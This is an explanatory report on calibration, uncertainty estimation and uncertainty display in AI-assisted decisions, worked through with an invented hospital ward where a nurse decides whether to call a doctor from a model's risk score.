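# Visualising uncertainty to support joint decision making by humans and AI systems

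## Basic ideas in joint decisions by people and AI systems

In a joint decision, an AI system supplies a prediction or recommendation, and a person makes, or can change, the final choice. For example, a judge may look at a computed risk of re-arrest before ruling on bail, or a surgeon may read a model's estimate before choosing an operation. Researchers mostly call this "AI-assisted" or "AI-advised" decision-making. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, the AI's advice supports the user's final judgment.

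Organisations often prefer this arrangement because it keeps a person in control of a predictive model. They also hope for complementarity, where person and system together decide better than either would alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this requires the person to consult the recommendation, infer how likely it is to be correct, and then decide whether to follow it. A recommendation shown without a probability gives almost no help with the inference, because "Call a doctor" looks the same whether the model estimates the probability of danger at 51% or 99%.

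Visual analytics is the research field that has worked longest on combining automated analysis and human judgment on one screen. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, define it as the combination of automated analysis techniques with interactive visualisations, for understanding, reasoning and deciding on the basis of very large and complex data. Visual analytics starts from an analysis task, looks for the best algorithm, and builds the graphics around whatever the algorithm cannot settle, whereas ordinary information visualisation need not involve an analysis task or an advanced algorithm. Keim and colleagues were concerned that fully automated methods work reliably only on well-understood problems and that their results come without an explanation, so people need some way to examine how a result came about when a decision turns out badly.

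VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010), a handbook from a European research project, describes visual analytics as a loop. The analyst cleans and merges the data, and an algorithm builds a model from it. The analyst then inspects a picture of the model, changes a parameter or picks a different algorithm, and runs it again. The analyst can also start with a picture of the data, form a hypothesis by eye, and check it with an automated method. Going back and forth between pictures and automated methods lets the analyst catch misleading intermediate results early. A nurse between two patients will not run such a loop, but a smaller version is useful to her, in which she sees a score and can click on it to see the measurements behind it.

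### An invented hospital ward

The rest of this report uses an invented hospital ward as its running example, with round numbers that a reader can check by hand. An AI system estimates each patient's chance of deteriorating within a day. A nurse looks at the system's display and decides whether to call a doctor. A call counts as a loss of 1 unit and prevents the harm, while a missed deterioration counts as a loss of 5 units.

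The system's output is a probability forecast, a number between 0 and 100% for an outcome that nobody yet knows. For example, the ADNEX model estimates before surgery how likely it is that an ovarian tumour is malignant. To turn a forecast into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which uses ADNEX as its worked case, argues that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, by considering the consequences of each error, rather than to maximise a statistical score.

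On the ward, let p be the probability that the patient deteriorates. Calling has a loss of 1 whatever happens. Not calling has a loss of 5 if the patient deteriorates, which is 5p on average. Calling is therefore the better choice when 5p is greater than 1, that is, when p exceeds 20%. At this threshold, staff accept up to four needless calls for each call that prevents harm. For ADNEX, a commonly recommended threshold is 10%, at which surgeons accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour.

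The ward has 100 patients in three risk groups. The plain version of its screen flags only patients whose score is above 50%.

| Score | Patients | Expected to deteriorate | Cost of calling, per patient | Average cost of not calling, per patient | Better choice | Plain screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | Do not call | No flag |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 1 | 1.50 | Call | No flag |
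| 70% | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3.50 | Call | Flag |

The plain screen already leads to the better choice for the 5% and 70% groups. It leads to the worse choice for the 30% group, because it shows these patients exactly as it shows the 60 patients at low risk, even though a call would reduce the average loss per patient from 1.5 units to 1. A careful nurse cannot correct for this by reasoning. Among the 90 patients without a flag, 12 are expected to deteriorate, or about 13%. If the missing flag is her only information, she is right not to call, because 13% is below the threshold. Nine of the ward's 19 expected deteriorations are therefore in a group she cannot identify.

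Moving the flag from 50% to 20% would fix the screen for these costs, but the costs vary. (A 50% threshold suits a ward where a missed deterioration costs only twice as much as a call.) Van Calster and his co-authors note that the weight of each consequence may vary with the patient, the patient's preferences, the healthcare system and even the clinician. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, their acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Suppose the only doctor on duty is handling an emergency and a call now costs 2 units. The threshold doubles to 40%, and the 30% group moves from "call" to "do not call" while the other two groups stay where they were. A nurse who sees the score can take the current costs into account, instead of relying on the one set built into a fixed flag.

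She also knows things that the system does not, such as how the patient looked ten minutes ago. How easily that knowledge can change the decision depends on the starting score, and the calculation is simplest in odds. A chance of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and the 20% threshold is odds of 1 to 4, so reassuring signs at the bedside need to cut the odds by only about two fifths before not calling becomes the better choice. For a patient at 70%, the signs would have to cut the odds by a factor of about nine, and for a patient at 5%, worrying signs would have to raise them almost fivefold. Ordinary bedside evidence can reverse the decision for patients in the middle group, so if the nurse and the system are to do better together than apart, much of the gain has to come from those patients.

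### When the numbers can bear the weight

All of this arithmetic is valid if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. On the ward, this means that about nine of the 30 patients with a score of 30% deteriorate. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) also assumes perfect calibration when it derives a treatment threshold from costs.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the order of the patients, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on data from two million patients. The models ranked people about equally well. The area under the curve, the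 usual measure of ranking, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Someone choosing by this measure alone would pick NICE Framingham, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, nearly twice the 110 selected by QRISK2-2011.

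Calibration is also a property of groups. The same 2019 paper distinguishes a moderate form, in which 10 of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the event, from a strong form, in which the estimate is right for every possible combination of patient characteristics. It calls the strong form utopian. A well-calibrated estimate of 30% may therefore cover some patients whose risk is nearer 15% and others whose risk is nearer 45%, which gives the nurse another reason to consider her own observations alongside it.

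A model that is well calibrated in one place may be poorly calibrated in another. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and the cases it was trained and tested on. University hospitals, for example, may treat more patients with the condition in question than regional hospitals do, and a model from a setting with high incidence may systematically overestimate risk where incidence is lower. Changes over time can have a similar effect. European fertility clinics have come under pressure to transfer fewer embryos per treatment, and such changes can worsen the calibration of models that predict the success of IVF. Now suppose that the ward's system came from a university hospital and that only 15% of the ward's patients with a score of 30% deteriorate. The screen looks the same as before, but not calling now costs 0.75 units on average and calling still costs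 1, so not calling has become the better choice.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Two patients can have the same risk score but different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and more or better data could reduce it. For example, one patient on the ward may resemble thousands of earlier patients, 30% of whom deteriorated, so her uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. Another patient may also have a score of 30%, but he has a rare combination of illnesses, and the training data include perhaps a dozen people like him. His uncertainty is largely epistemic, and another thousand similar records might move his score to 10% or to 60%.

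The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss, the standard example of pure chance, could be predicted better than chance by someone who knew the coin's full physical state. Uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model of the toss can therefore be epistemic in another. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, a blood test might reduce uncertainty about a patient when more records would not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the distinction is a decision about where to stop refining the model, not a fact about the world. That seems right, and the distinction is still useful,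 but "irreducible" always means "irreducible with these measurements and this kind of model".

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes a sharper criticism, that machine-learning researchers use each of these two terms for several different mathematical quantities. It proposes starting from the decision instead. The uncertainty in a forecast is then the loss a person should expect after taking the best action the forecast allows, so two people with different decisions to make may need different measures of uncertainty. In the ward example, variance, a common measure, is highest when the probability of a yes-or-no outcome is 50%. But at 50% the nurse's choice is clear, since her expected loss is 2.5 units if she doesn't call and 1 if she does. Her close decisions are around 20%. A display that shaded the scores near 50% as "most uncertain" would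 draw her attention away from them.

If the 30% fairly summarises what the model has learned, the nurse should make the same decision about whether to call now for both patients. The difference between the patients still matters for how readily she lets her own impression outweigh the score, and for whether she orders a test or asks a colleague who has seen such a case. The percentage alone does not help her with these choices. Whether a model can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the estimation method.

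### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a much older review by Lee and See from research on autopilots and industrial controls, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is how the person acts on the advice, whether by following it, adjusting to it or rejecting it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, a nurse who gives the system top marks in a questionnaire and then ignores its flags has high trust and low reliance. An operator may also trust a machine but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) add in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone with little trust in a system may still have to rely on it.

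Reliance is observable only when the person and the AI system disagree. If the nurse was going to call anyway, her call is not evidence of the flag's effect. Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance accordingly, as the probability that the person takes the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own.

Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See describe examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit these could have brought. On the ward, a nurse underrelies if she dismisses a well-founded flag. She overrelies if she is uneasy about a patient but drops the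 matter because she takes the absence of a flag as an all-clear.

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A known weakness of this definition is that "right" can mean right given the outcome or right given the information available. Of the 30 patients with a 30% risk, about 21 will not deteriorate. If advice is judged by the outcome, the advice to call for those 21 was wrong and a nurse who followed it overrelied, even though calling was the better choice for each of them given what was known at the time. Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition does not separate a person's beliefs about how often the AI is correct from the choice the person makes in a particular case. They instead compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

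### From estimate to decision

*The Role of Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Visual Analytics* describes how uncertainty enters a system with the data and passes through its parts, each of which can add more, until it reaches the user and may impair the decision. In a joint decision, this path has four stages: estimate, display, reading and decision. On the ward, the model may estimate a patient's risk at 30% when the true figure is 15%, and nothing in the system records the error. The screen may omit a sound estimate of 30% because it is below the threshold for a flag, so the nurse never sees information that the system has. She may see "30%" and read it as "probably fine". Or she may read it correctly and still not call the doctor, because he was short with her the last time. The following sections cover these stages in order.

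## How a model estimates the uncertainty of its own output

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class, which can be any number. Its last step uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. On the ward, the classes are "deteriorates within a day" and "does not deteriorate", and the 30% on the nurse's screen is the softmax output for deterioration.

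This step does not ensure that 30% of such patients deteriorate. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the network gives a high probability to what happened. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how this can produce overconfidence. Once a large network classifies almost all its training cases correctly, it can lower the loss further only by moving its probabilities closer to 100%, and those probabilities are then too high for new cases.

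The same paper compares a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network designed in 2016 at sorting images into 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. During one stretch of training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while calibration got worse. Guo, Pleiss and their co-authors do not claim to have proved what causes this. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites later mathematical results in which calibration does not simply worsen as models grow.

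### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction leaves the trained network as it is and divides all its scores by a single number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score for class k, pₖ is its corrected probability, and the sum covers all classes. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. To find T, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out, developers take cases with known outcomes and choose the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. They normally use cases held back from training, because the network's confidence on its own training cases is a poor guide to new ones. (Users of language models may know the same parameter as the setting that controls how random the text is.)

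With two classes, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A raw output of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. A raw output of 10% becomes 25%.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the scores that never changes which class is most likely. The model's accuracy therefore stays the same, which is part of the method's appeal, but the correction can still change many decisions. The nurse's threshold for calling the doctor is 20%, so if the correction moves a patient's risk from 10% to 25%, calling becomes the better choice even though "does not deteriorate" is still the more likely class.

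With two classes, temperature scaling leaves an estimate of 50% unchanged and moves all others either towards 50% or away from it, so it cannot lower all the estimates of a model that overestimates risk throughout. It can also make calibration worse when the calibration set is small. If the classifier makes no errors on that set, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero and every prediction becomes more extreme. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at or above 1 to prevent this.

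### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error summarises in one number how far a model is from being calibrated. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the cases. Suppose the hospital follows 1,000 patients and finds the following:

| Score | Patients | Deteriorated | Observed rate | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
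|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 points | 0 |
| 30% | 300 | 45 | 15% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points | 1.0 |

The expected calibration error is 5.5 percentage points, but this figure does not show whether the errors affect decisions. Overestimating the risk as 70% does not change the nurse's decision, because the real risk of 60% is also well above the nurse's threshold, but the overestimate at 30% leads the nurse to call about patients whose real risk, 15%, is below it.

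Guo, Pleiss and colleagues use a version of expected calibration error that compares the model's confidence in its predicted class with how often that class is correct. A 30% risk then counts as 70% confidence in "does not deteriorate" and goes into the same bin as a 70% risk. The predicted class is correct for 315 of the 400 patients in this bin, or about 79%, and the error falls to 3.5 points even though the forecasts have not changed. The model overestimates risk in both groups, but this makes it underconfident about the 300 patients with a 30% forecast and overconfident about the 100 with a 70% forecast, so the two errors partly cancel. A ward that acts on the risk itself needs the version in the table.

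No single temperature can correct these forecasts, because lowering 30% to 15% requires a temperature below 1, which would raise the 70% forecast. An older method, histogram binning, would replace each score with the observed rate in its bin, giving 5%, 15% and 60%. Each bin needs many cases, because one deterioration among ten patients changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

### Ensembles and the entropy split

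Even a calibrated probability does not show how much evidence supports it. An ensemble gives some indication of this. Developers train several models on the same task, typically with different random starting values, and average their forecasts. If the models disagree about a patient, the training data did not determine a single prediction for that patient. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts of it switched off.

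To turn disagreement into a number, researchers commonly use entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no forecast is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when its probability is 50%. For an ensemble of models, the entropy of the members' averaged forecast is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. The rest is the epistemic part. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) traces this split to a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues, and *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) applies it to ensembles in the same form.

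Two patients with the same average forecast can differ completely on this measure:

| | Members' forecasts | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | All 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Patient B | Half 2%, half 98% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

At 50%, the nurse should call for both patients, at a loss of 1 unit each. Suppose that a specialist could tell her which ensemble members to believe. This would change nothing for Patient A. For Patient B, there is an even chance that the specialist would confirm the 2% forecast, and the nurse could then skip the call at an average loss of 0.1 units. If the ensemble's forecasts can be taken at face value, her expected loss for Patient B is therefore 0.55 units with the specialist's opinion and 1 unit without it, so the opinion is worth up to 0.45 units.

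Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing the Unknown* that adding variables may reduce aleatoric uncertainty but generally increases epistemic uncertainty. If the ward's system also used a blood test, for example, the same number of past patients would have to cover many more combinations of measurements.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Some systems forecast a number, such as a patient's blood pressure in six hours. A model can then output a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every range of values. Often this is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance, and the interval from 1.96 standard deviations below the mean to 1.96 above it should contain the true value 95% of the time. (The counterpart for a classifier is a prediction set, a list of possible answers.)

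The variance of an ensemble's forecast splits into two parts, much as its entropy does. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. For example, if half the members forecast a systolic pressure of 110 and half forecast 130, all with a standard deviation of 10, the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 100. The total variance of 200 gives a 95% interval of roughly 92 to 148. If every member had forecast 120 with the same standard deviation, the interval would have been about 100 to 140.

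Another way to calculate an interval is to vary the input slightly. For the experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) made 100 copies of each case with a little random noise added, ran them all through the same model, and displayed the range that contained 95% of the resulting probabilities. This range measures how sensitive the forecast is to small changes in the input, so it can be narrow even when the model is confidently wrong.

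Marusich and colleagues checked the result against the known outcomes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Wrongly predicted cases had high scores, but any forecast on the wrong side of 50% must score above 0.25, so the check is weak evidence of whether the interval's width is informative. They write that without known outcomes the method would be "reckless and naive". Their findings about people therefore concern a display that no hospital could produce in this way for new patients.

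### Whether the two parts can be separated

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the split of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the definitions conflict. In their main example, which is close to Patient B's case, a model has narrowed the probability down to either 0 or 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the possible explanations, but close to its minimum if it means the number of them, because only two are left. A third group of researchers measures how far a case lies from the training data, which the example does not specify.

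Kirchhof and his co-authors also cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, who found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of a wide range of methods. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the cases in the same order, and 0 when the orders are unrelated. At 0.999, the two numbers contain practically the same information, so a display that showed both would appear to give the nurse more information but would add almost none.

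Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, identify a more specific fault. They simulated data with a known amount of noise and trained an ensemble of ten networks on it. In one region the true curve was hard to learn and had almost no noise, so nearly all the uncertainty there should have been epistemic. All ten networks missed the curve in the same way. The ensemble attributed their shared error to noise in the data, so it estimated high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty when the reverse was true.

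They also found that the ensemble underestimated how much its forecasts would vary with a different sample of training data. Its members had different random starting values but had all learned from the same records. To measure the missing variation, the researchers drew 20 new datasets and trained ten models on each, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in a hospital. For the ward's patient with a rare combination of illnesses, if every member learned from the same dozen similar patients, all of them may output 30%, and the ensemble will report low uncertainty despite having so few similar cases.

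The entropy split has a related weakness. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the split's epistemic part can be a very poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, even in simple simulations with the right kind of model. The paper still finds this part useful for choosing which cases to label next, where only the near-term gain matters.

Other researchers have tried to build models that separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty better. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate sets of parameters for the two estimates, one on the model's prediction errors and the other on the ambiguity of the labels. Across five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without harming predictions, and the aleatoric estimates tracked how ambiguous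 human annotators found the cases. The method is promising where several people have labelled each case, but the ward has only one recorded outcome per patient, so it lacks that training signal. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between the estimates among the methods it compares on three datasets with numerical outcomes.

A low correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a method has separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty of each kind. With epistemic uncertainty defined as the spread of the functions still plausible given the data, the two true quantities had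 an average rank correlation of 0.42. A method whose estimates were uncorrelated would therefore have been wrong. Plain ensembles of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so by this standard they did not entangle the two kinds too much.

Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked a fuller measure that includes the model's systematic error, which fits the fault that Jiménez and his co-authors describe. The tests covered only numerical forecasts from tables of data, so they do not refute the very high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes counting systematic error as a separate term. That would make this error explicit,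 but estimating it would still require a comparison with real outcomes.

The critics' argument is stronger for individual patients, but the defenders have shown that the epistemic estimate is somewhat informative, especially for ranking cases. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating it as a lower bound. This suggests that a high estimate is a good reason for the ward's screen to display a warning such as "few similar patients", but a low estimate does not justify a label such as "well understood", because the members may all share the same mistake.

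### What the methods assume

Temperature scaling assumes that one number can correct the whole range of scores. The entropy split assumes that the ensemble's members represent the explanations that are still plausible, and a 95% interval from a normal distribution assumes that the errors follow that distribution. Developers can check the first and third assumptions if they have enough held-out cases.

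All the methods also assume that new cases resemble the data used to fit them. For calibration, Guo, Pleiss and their co-authors explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test cases come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted at a university hospital may therefore be wrong for the ward. The ward can refit the temperature on its own records once it has enough outcomes, but this will not account for changes too recent to appear in those records, such as a treatment introduced last week.

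## What the system does not know and what the user is not told

Three probabilities matter when a nurse decides about one patient. Let p be the frequency with which relevantly similar patients deteriorate, q the probability the model outputs, and b the nurse's belief after she has seen the screen. Her total error is the sum of two gaps:

p − b = (p − q) + (q − b)

The gap between p and q is uncertainty unknown to the system, because the model's own estimate leaves it out. The gap between q and b is uncertainty not conveyed to the user, because the screen omits q or the nurse misreads it. These names are not standard terminology, but they are useful because a new display can change only b, while bringing q closer to p takes better data or a better model.

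An independent inquiry, the Butler Review, found that the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons left out expressions of uncertainty in the original intelligence assessments or did not make them clear enough (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*). People can also misread uncertainty when it is shown in full. Hullman and Christiansen, in *How to Get Better at Embracing Unknowns*, describe the cone on hurricane maps, which widens from the storm's current position to show the area it might cross in the coming days. Many people mistake the cone's width for the size of the future storm.

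Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) note in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* that readers still treat a forecast as uncertain when the display shows no uncertainty. Readers judge how uncertain it is from their own assumptions, which vary widely and may not fit the evidence, so two nurses can look at the same display and end up with different values of b.

### Which patients count as similar

A patient either deteriorates or does not, so the probability p exists only relative to a group. *Visual Analytics and Uncertainty* (MacEachren, 2015) summarises a distinction by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky between two ways of judging a case. One, which yields p, treats the case as a member of a class whose frequencies people know or can estimate. The other considers the tendencies of the particular case.

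The choice of class can make a large gap appear or vanish. In the calibration table of the previous section, 30 of the 600 patients with a score of 5% deteriorated, exactly as forecast. Suppose ten of these patients were on the hospital's kidney ward and four of them deteriorated. Of the other 590, 26 deteriorated, or 4.4%. For a kidney patient with a score of 5%, p is 5% if the class is everyone with that score and 40% if it is only kidney patients with that score. The model passes the calibration check even though it badly underestimates the risk for these kidney patients.

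A class can be too narrow, since the frequency in a class of one patient is always 0 or 100%. A useful class is defined by what staff could know when they decide, and has enough patients to measure how often the outcome occurs. Ten patients are too few for a firm figure, so the 40% is an assumption here. Anyone who claims that a model is wrong about a patient should therefore say which class they mean.

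The three probabilities also differ in how easily a hospital can learn them. The system stores q, and a researcher can ask the nurse for b, but estimating p requires the outcomes of many similar patients.

### Two patients

Patients A and B are new examples, unrelated to the pair in the entropy table. Patient A is on the nurse's usual ward, in the group with a 30% risk. The model's estimate is right, so p and q are both 30%. The plain screen shows only "not flagged", so the nurse puts the risk at 13%, the average for patients without a flag, and does not call. The expected loss is 1.5 units. If the screen showed the 30%, the nurse would call, and the expected loss would be 1 unit.

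Patient B is on the kidney ward, which the nurse is also covering tonight. The training data included no records from that ward. The model gives B a risk of 5%, but 40% of kidney patients with this score deteriorate. The average loss is 2 units if the nurse does not call and 1 unit if she does, so she should call. The plain screen also shows "not flagged" for B, and if she assumes the usual 13% risk, she will not call.

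Showing B's score makes matters worse. If the nurse starts from an estimate of 13%, worrying signs at the bedside need to raise the odds by a factor of about 1.7 to reach the 20% threshold for calling. If the nurse starts from 5%, the factor is almost 5. The screen displays the model's output accurately, but it falsely reassures the nurse about the patient who most needs a doctor.

### How the two gaps combine

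The nurse calls when b is above 20%, and she should call when p is above 20%. If b and p are on the same side of the threshold, her error costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, she loses |5p − 1| units more than necessary, on average. With each gap either present or absent there are four combinations, and when both are present they can add up or cancel:

| Gaps | Example | p | q | b | Nurse's choice | Better choice | Extra loss |
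|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A, score shown | 30% | 30% | 30% | Call | Call | 0 |
| Not conveyed to the user | A, plain screen | 30% | 30% | 13% | Do not call | Call | 0.5 |
| Unknown to the system | B, score shown | 40% | 5% | 5% | Do not call | Call | 1 |
| Both, adding up | C, plain screen | 40% | 25% | 13% | Do not call | Call | 1 |
| Both, cancelling | D, plain screen | 15% | 30% | 13% | Do not call | Do not call | 0 |

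The model's estimate of 25% for patient C is 15 percentage points too low, but showing it still helps because it is above the threshold, so the nurse calls.

For patient D, the model overestimates the risk, and the nurse makes the better choice only because the plain screen doesn't show her the estimate. If the hospital improves the display and shows her the 30%, she calls, and the expected loss rises from 0.75 to 1. A hospital that saw decisions get worse after such a change might blame the display when the fault was in the estimate. It might also wrongly take good decisions about patients like D as evidence that the model or the plain screen is sound.

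### When the nurse knows something the system lacks

A hospital should sometimes want q and b to differ. *Beyond Quantification* (Flynn, 2025) summarises a paper by Delacroix and colleagues that uses domestic abuse as an example. A medical system may be highly confident about a patient's symptoms but have no information about the social circumstances that make a doctor suspect abuse.

Suppose a patient on the ward has a score of 5% and has become confused since the morning, which the nurse notices but the system does not record. Suppose also that 25% of patients with this score and new confusion deteriorate. The nurse reads the 5% correctly, raises her own estimate to 25% and calls. The gap between q and b is 20 points, even though the screen conveyed everything the system had. To tell this case from a misreading, a researcher has to ask the nurse both what the system estimates and what she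 herself believes. Only a wrong or missing answer to the first question is evidence that uncertainty was not conveyed.

The nurse's own knowledge can also mislead her if the system has already used it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats an AI system's signal and their own partly overlapping information as independent, and so counts the shared part twice. For example, a patient's well-calibrated score of 15% already takes his rapid pulse into account. The nurse feels the rapid pulse, doubles the odds and arrives at 26%. She therefore calls, at a loss of 1 unit, when the loss from not calling would have been 0.75.

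In the paper's mathematical model, a person who makes this mistake still benefits from the AI system when the overlap is small. At intermediate overlap, the person makes worse decisions with a weak system than with none, and only a sufficiently capable system makes up for the double counting. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that the ward's screen should list the measurements used to calculate each score, so that the nurse can check whether the pulse is among them.

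### Why this is not the aleatoric and epistemic distinction

"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe why an outcome is uncertain, while the two gaps describe where the information is missing. Uncertainty unknown to the system is therefore not the same as epistemic uncertainty, although both involve missing knowledge. Patient A's uncertainty, for example, may be almost entirely aleatoric, and the plain screen still does not show it.

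The uncertainty about Patient B is largely epistemic, and an ensemble might capture part of it. Suppose nine of ten ensemble members forecast about 3% for B and one forecasts 25%, for an average of about 5%. The disagreement among them reflects the part of the uncertainty that the system has estimated. If the screen shows only the average, the nurse does not see this disagreement. The ensemble misses the rest of the uncertainty, because no member's forecast comes near 40%.

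The ensemble could also have agreed completely. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) shows how to find inputs that lie outside the range of the training data but that a given model is mathematically certain to classify with high confidence. This confidence reflects the shape of the function the model learned and is not based on any evidence about such inputs.

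*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) uses "predictive uncertainty" for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty combined. This term also fails to cover what the user is not told, because even a perfect estimate of the total doesn't help a nurse if the screen doesn't show it.

### Unknown unknowns

The best-known terms for missing knowledge come from a February 2002 briefing by Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, which *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) quotes at its start. He distinguished known unknowns, which people know they do not know, from unknown unknowns, which they do not know they do not know.

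Machine-learning researchers use the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" more narrowly. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), following earlier work by Attenberg and colleagues, defines the first as cases in which a model errs with low confidence and the second as cases in which it errs with high confidence. In the paper's example, colour perfectly separates cats from dogs in the training data, so the model labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Methods that look for low-confidence cases cannot find such errors.

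*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) examines a problem close to patient B's in real courses. The study looked for unknown unknowns, or confident errors, in a model that predicted students' success from their activity in online and flipped courses (in which students prepare before class). Such an error can lead an instructor not to help a student who needs it. The researchers found these errors to be a critical problem and concluded that the model's confidence alone is not enough to judge its predictions.

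However, a definition based on single errors does not match the gap between p and q. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) argues that such a definition ignores the purpose of confidence scores. Of 60 patients with a correct risk estimate of 5%, about three will deteriorate. If 95% counts as high confidence, the definition treats all three as unknown unknowns, even though the model's probability was right. It also does not count the six in ten patients like B who will not deteriorate as errors, even though the model's probability was far too low for them too. Using frequencies avoids both problems but requires many outcomes.

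The definition also leaves out the user. The model estimates a 30% risk for Patient A, so this patient is not an unknown unknown for the model, but the nurse may not realise she is missing anything.

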